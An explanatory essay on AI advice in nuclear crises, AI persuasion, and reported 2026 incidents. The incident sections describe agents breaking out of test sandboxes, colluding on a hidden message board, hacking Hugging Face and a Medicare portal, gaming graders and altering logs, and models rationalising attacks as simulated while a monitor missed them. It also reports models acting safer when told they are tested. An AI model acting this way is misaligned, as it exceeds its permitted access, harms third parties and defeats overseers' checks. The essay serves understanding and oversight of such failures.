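A government might ask AI for advice in a crisis, when people are tired and frightened. In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of simulated rival nuclear superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had made the choice was told this was an accident.

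In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. Claude also used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident made an already extreme choice worse.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced the violence after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

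GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of the games that didn't. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have thought it unusually restrained. Real crises can also have deadlines, as in the false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, which both left people only minutes to decide.

No people played the same games, so the results don't show whether human leaders would have done better. Payne also told some models that they led a declining power whose rivals were watching for weakness, and every game had a winner. The models may have treated nuclear weapons as a way to win a game.

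In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint when they asked models for advice on single decisions. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on crises, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

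Part of the difference arises because Payne counted the games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below his figures, so the rest of the difference must come from other factors, such as the models, the scenarios or the presence of an opponent that retaliates.

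Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions about crises. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and neither in others. People vary as well, as the officers aboard B-59 did, but the researchers had no human answers for comparison. One advantage of software is that an adviser can put the same question to a model a hundred times and see how much the answers differ, which nobody could have done with Savitsky.

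The models did not reliably favour arms control, and two of them declined to cooperate in about 70 per cent of their answers. But the test allowed them only to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, roughly as human negotiators do.

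In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same four crisis exercises that American students had played. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The students were not necessarily right, but a model that agrees with people at the start of a crisis may not agree with them later.

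A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. He then added one sentence telling them that the question was a test of alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The models gave less weight to the chance of winning and to public support, but he found no clear increase in the relative weight they gave to civilian deaths. A government that relied on openly labelled safety tests could therefore buy a model that is more willing to start a war in use than it appeared to be in the tests.

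### Persuasion without better judgement

An AI system that helps people reason can also change their minds without improving their reasoning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

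Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them on the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead but did not eliminate it.

Speed seems to explain most of AI's advantage. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to replies of human length and speed, the average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experiments, persuasion depended on how many claims people heard, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.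 People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

AI could weaken group judgement. In a debate about whether to pause AI development, the side with more computing power could win by producing more arguments than anyone could check. The companies that build the models could also decide which positions their systems argue for, and they would have a financial interest in the outcome.

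In another experiment, which used real money, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than they would have otherwise, while professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence. But five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

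A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a country's policy for long. But hundreds of millions of people talk to AI systems every week, and these experiments did not test the effect of daily conversations. The same abilities could inform people if developers made accuracy a priority, since some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

### When everyone asks the same assistant

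Groups can be wiser than their members because different people make different mistakes. Suppose 100 people estimate a number, each is typically wrong by 10 points, and their errors are independent. The errors mostly cancel, so the average is typically wrong by 1 point.

Now suppose they all consult one AI assistant. It makes each person more accurate, reducing the typical error from 10 points to 8, but it also gives them some of the same mistakes. If *s* is the typical individual error, *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors and *n* is the number of people, the typical error of the average is:

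*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

With a correlation of 0.25, the group's error is about 4 points, four times what it was before, even though every member has become a better judge.

The example exaggerates the danger because people already share many errors from reading the same news. If the correlation between their errors was 0.25 before they had the assistant, it would have to rise to about 0.4 to cancel the benefit.

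There is some evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers rated the stories more highly when the writers could get ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to each other. It is less clear whether AI has the same effect on opinions about nuclear or AI policy. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* cites other research in which AI increased the variety of topics that groups raised while brainstorming.

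Using models from several companies would help if they made different mistakes. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The six models scored 0.41 among themselves, and adding the students lowered this only to 0.39. On that evidence, the models agree with each other only slightly more than a mixed group of models and students does. A group could also preserve its range of views, at no cost, by asking members to write down their own before anyone consults an assistant.

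### Tools that also help conspirators

Companies could use coordination tools to fix prices. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that even simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Without exchanging messages, the programs learned to punish a rival's price cut with cuts of their own and then return to high prices. The brighter students in the prisoner's dilemma sustained cooperation in much the same way, but cooperation between sellers would make customers pay more.

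Plotters also have trouble trusting one another, which protects everyone else. If a coup needs 100 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of informing the police, the plot has about a 37 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. A confidential system that let the plotters check one another's loyalty would raise that chance further.

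Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that coordination tools could help small cliques take and keep power. They worry especially about tools for making binding commitments. A government could programme a threat that it could not withdraw, and so force a rival to give way. If both governments did this, neither could back down, whereas the leaders Schelling described could change their minds until the last moment.

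Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools design sketches* links to another instalment, on "defense-favoured coordination", meaning tools that should help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. One possible safeguard is to let a regulator or a court inspect every agreement a negotiation system makes. This would be easier to apply to companies than to states. It would deter price-fixing, but rival governments want such a system because it keeps their secrets, and they have no regulator above them that they both trust.

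### Advice that arrives in time

Better advice helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose officials notice half of all serious dangers in time and act on a fifth of those, so they deal with 10 per cent of the total. An AI system that helped them notice 90 per cent of the dangers would raise this to 18 per cent. Without the system, they could reach 20 per cent by acting on two-fifths of the dangers they already notice.

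In early January 2020, an AI forecaster might have helped governments anticipate the pandemic. By February they had the warning, but mostly lacked a reason to accept the political damage of acting on it. An AI tool could perhaps have given them a reason by showing voters the harm a delay would do. The trials have tested how well AI helps people reach a decision, but have not followed a government or company to see whether it acts sooner.

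Tessler and colleagues describe how slow group decisions can be. In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair. Officials consulted patients, doctors and others affected, and the resulting rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator might have drafted acceptable compromises much faster. It would probably have done less to speed up the gathering of medical evidence or official approval.

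Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognize that the AI is often not the obstacle, and they suggest making the tools easier to use, earning a reputation for reliability and preparing important institutions to adopt them quickly. But fast adoption is dangerous when a tool is unreliable. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Software could still prepare the assessments and options given to a president, who might have ten minutes to decide and no time to ask the same question five times.

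## What AI incidents and slowdowns in 2026 showed

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several outside organizations. Nobody had told the agents to do this and their makers had not intended it, but people missed chances to prevent each break-in. The cases therefore show technology and human limitations creating danger together, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that built the agents.

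### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack, so that it knows which safeguards to add. In July 2026 it ran such a test, ExploitGym, on tens of thousands of agents with the usual safeguards turned off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around these limits and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers.

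The behaviour had started two months earlier, during training. An agent that was missing a file left a note in a system all the agents used to get software, asking the others for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the system became an unplanned message board.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring program.

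Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They had worked out the required answers within hours. They had read that the scoring program would also check how they got those answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

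Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical, and left. But METR found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90 per cent of them soon joined in. One agent held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop this. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the later incident did not know what this meant. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared system had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They closed the gaps they could see and restarted the hacking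 tests two days later, and the agents rebuilt their message board the next day. Perrow would have expected this new failure, which had a different cause from the one they had fixed.

OpenAI had programs that read its models' reasoning and looked for misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that if it had, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. Three days later it found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

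METR's review gives some independent support to the account of what the agents did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove private information from their report, although METR says it disclosed any important removals there. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation from the review, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI.

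### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until the review, and neither did the two organizations that Anthropic initially reached.

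Three different models responded to this mistake in different ways.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It recognized that the systems it had reached were real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
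- An unreleased research model attacked a real company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

This is like comparing countries that faced the same virus, except that here the human mistake stayed the same and the technology varied. The comparison is weak because each model had a different task. When Anthropic later reran the research model from earlier points in its attack, the model usually continued attacking.

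In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew that view in a later assessment, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but acted much as before until the evidence was unambiguous.

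The later assessment also describes a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

The cause may lie partly in how Anthropic trained its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about them as false alarms. In April Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month, and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use.

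Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, to see how such tasks affect a model's behavior. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and tampered with its own score. It had not behaved as badly before this training. Of all the evidence from 2026, this comes closest to a controlled experiment, and it supports both sides. People's failure to check the tasks can produce the misconduct, but the model also learned much broader misconduct than the cheating it was rewarded for, which nobody had chosen to teach it.

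### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, but nobody had asked it to hack anything.

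Most of the human failure came after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody in the government notices, and OpenAI finds the breach only in a review of old runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knows about the breach but does not tell the government |
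| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travels from a public email inbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI sent its warning to an address for the public to report security problems, and nobody there read it for almost 36 hours. Staff then confirmed the weakness, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. They told Australia's digital intelligence agency the day they confirmed the weakness and the responsible minister's office two days later, but the prime minister's office did not hear until 19 September. A ministerial aide worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and a security official planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

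Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts before it spoke. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he accepted OpenAI should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

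That gives companies the same bad incentive that countries have in an outbreak. OpenAI looked for incidents and reported one, and Albanese said he would seek advice on whether to refer it to the police. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report. A legal duty to search and report would reduce the advantage of not looking. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

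### Promises, pauses and agreements

Anthropic had already weakened its best-known promise to slow down before any of these incidents became public. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning, familiar from the nuclear arms race, is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival overtake it.

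Yet both companies paused some of their work that summer, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI also said in August that much of its work on Astra, its next model, would remain on hold until it met stricter security requirements.

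These pauses were real sacrifices, but fairly small ones. A two-week pause uses up about 15 per cent of a three-month lead. Each company also had selfish reasons to stop, since OpenAI's agents had broken into its own network as well. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to restart.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Shelving a planned release is stronger evidence than a short pause that a company can put safety ahead of competition, though releasing an unreliable model might also have hurt OpenAI's business.

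Meanwhile, industry employees called for coordination in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed. The company distinguishes slowing down alone from slowing down together with others, which it thinks requires government involvement and some means of verification. Rivals might also need government permission, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break competition law.

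In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

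According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 22 countries, including Australia, called for global oversight of AI on 21 September, and two days later Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for strong global standards.

Two agreements followed that month. The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding, as the nuclear hotline can, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Then Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, which no court can enforce.

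None of these promises, pauses or agreements legally requires anyone to slow down. The promise to admit evaluators may still matter, because outsiders could then tell whether a company had paused. But companies may break their promises because nobody knows how capable a system must be before losing control of it becomes fatal. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments often broke theirs when the danger point was uncertain.

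### Careless people or surprising systems?

People who mainly blame human limitations can point to a missed check in every case. OpenAI did not monitor the tests and let a suspicious run continue. Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open. The Australian agency did not notice the intruder, and OpenAI took weeks to tell the agency. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own report that the company failed to act on several warnings.

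The precautions were mostly ordinary, and the companies' own tests suggest they would have worked. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and controls from its public products. Anthropic believes that properly isolating its tests would have prevented its incidents. Anthropic's trouble with training tasks also seems to have come from haste, because people were making the tasks faster than others could check them. Competition gives every company a reason to accept a backlog of safety checks instead of waiting for it to clear, though that doesn't prove the haste was deliberate.

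People who mainly blame the technology can reply that these were among the more cautious developers, and their systems still surprised them. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, but the agents got through by finding unknown flaws. It had trained some agents to work together on shared tasks, and thinks this is why others began to cooperate without permission. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict what Mythos 5 would do, and its researchers could not find a single cause afterwards. When they ran one of their newer monitoring programs on the record, the program missed the attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

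Carefulness also seems to be only a partial remedy. Anthropic built a simulated test that models could solve only by going outside the systems they were permitted to use. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic doesn't know how well these figures apply to real systems, but better training seems to have reduced the problem without solving it.

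Differences between models at OpenAI also suggest that the model mattered as well as the supervision. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's review, attributes most of the activity to one unusually persistent research model and roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran under the same weak supervision, but the difference may partly reflect how many agents used each one.

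OpenAI considers the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The evidence supports this. If the connection had been closed, Mythos 5 would have had no real systems to attack, and if it had stopped at the first sign that the internet was real, the open connection would have done little harm. The harm depended on both causes together, so it can't be divided into a share for each.

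The two explanations differ more in what they imply for later systems. Human failures were enough to let these models' misconduct cause real damage, and people could correct most of those failures within weeks. Nobody has yet shown how to remove the misconduct itself, and this problem matters more as systems get better at bypassing barriers. A perfectly coordinated industry would have had time to fix its tests, but it would still have needed to find out why Mythos 5 explained away the evidence.

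### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Nobody died in these incidents, and people regained control. In OpenAI's case, they began stopping the tests soon after the alert of 19 July. This is somewhat reassuring about present systems, but the incidents cannot test the part of the misalignment argument that concerns systems people could not switch off.

The agents' aims were also narrow, and nothing they did looks like part of a plan to take power. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to escape oversight. Some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions, but METR found that they were nearly always trying to fool the scoring program rather than people.

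Cappelen and colleagues expect capable systems to tend to seek extra resources, while Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that they do. The OpenAI case supports Cappelen and colleagues, because the agents sought passwords, access and help from other agents merely to pass a test. But many of the tasks were impossible by legitimate means, and OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, so the behaviour may have depended on those conditions.

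The number of known cases is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate can't be read as the chance that a Claude model will attack a real system, because many of the runs may never have reached the internet and all of them were tests of hacking. A low rate also doesn't guarantee safety when companies run millions of agents, since a single run can cause harm.

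Almost everything known about these break-ins comes from companies that searched their records and chose to publish what they found. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. Other developers may have had fewer incidents, or may have searched less thoroughly. If the count rises in 2027, agents may be getting worse, or more companies may simply have started to look.
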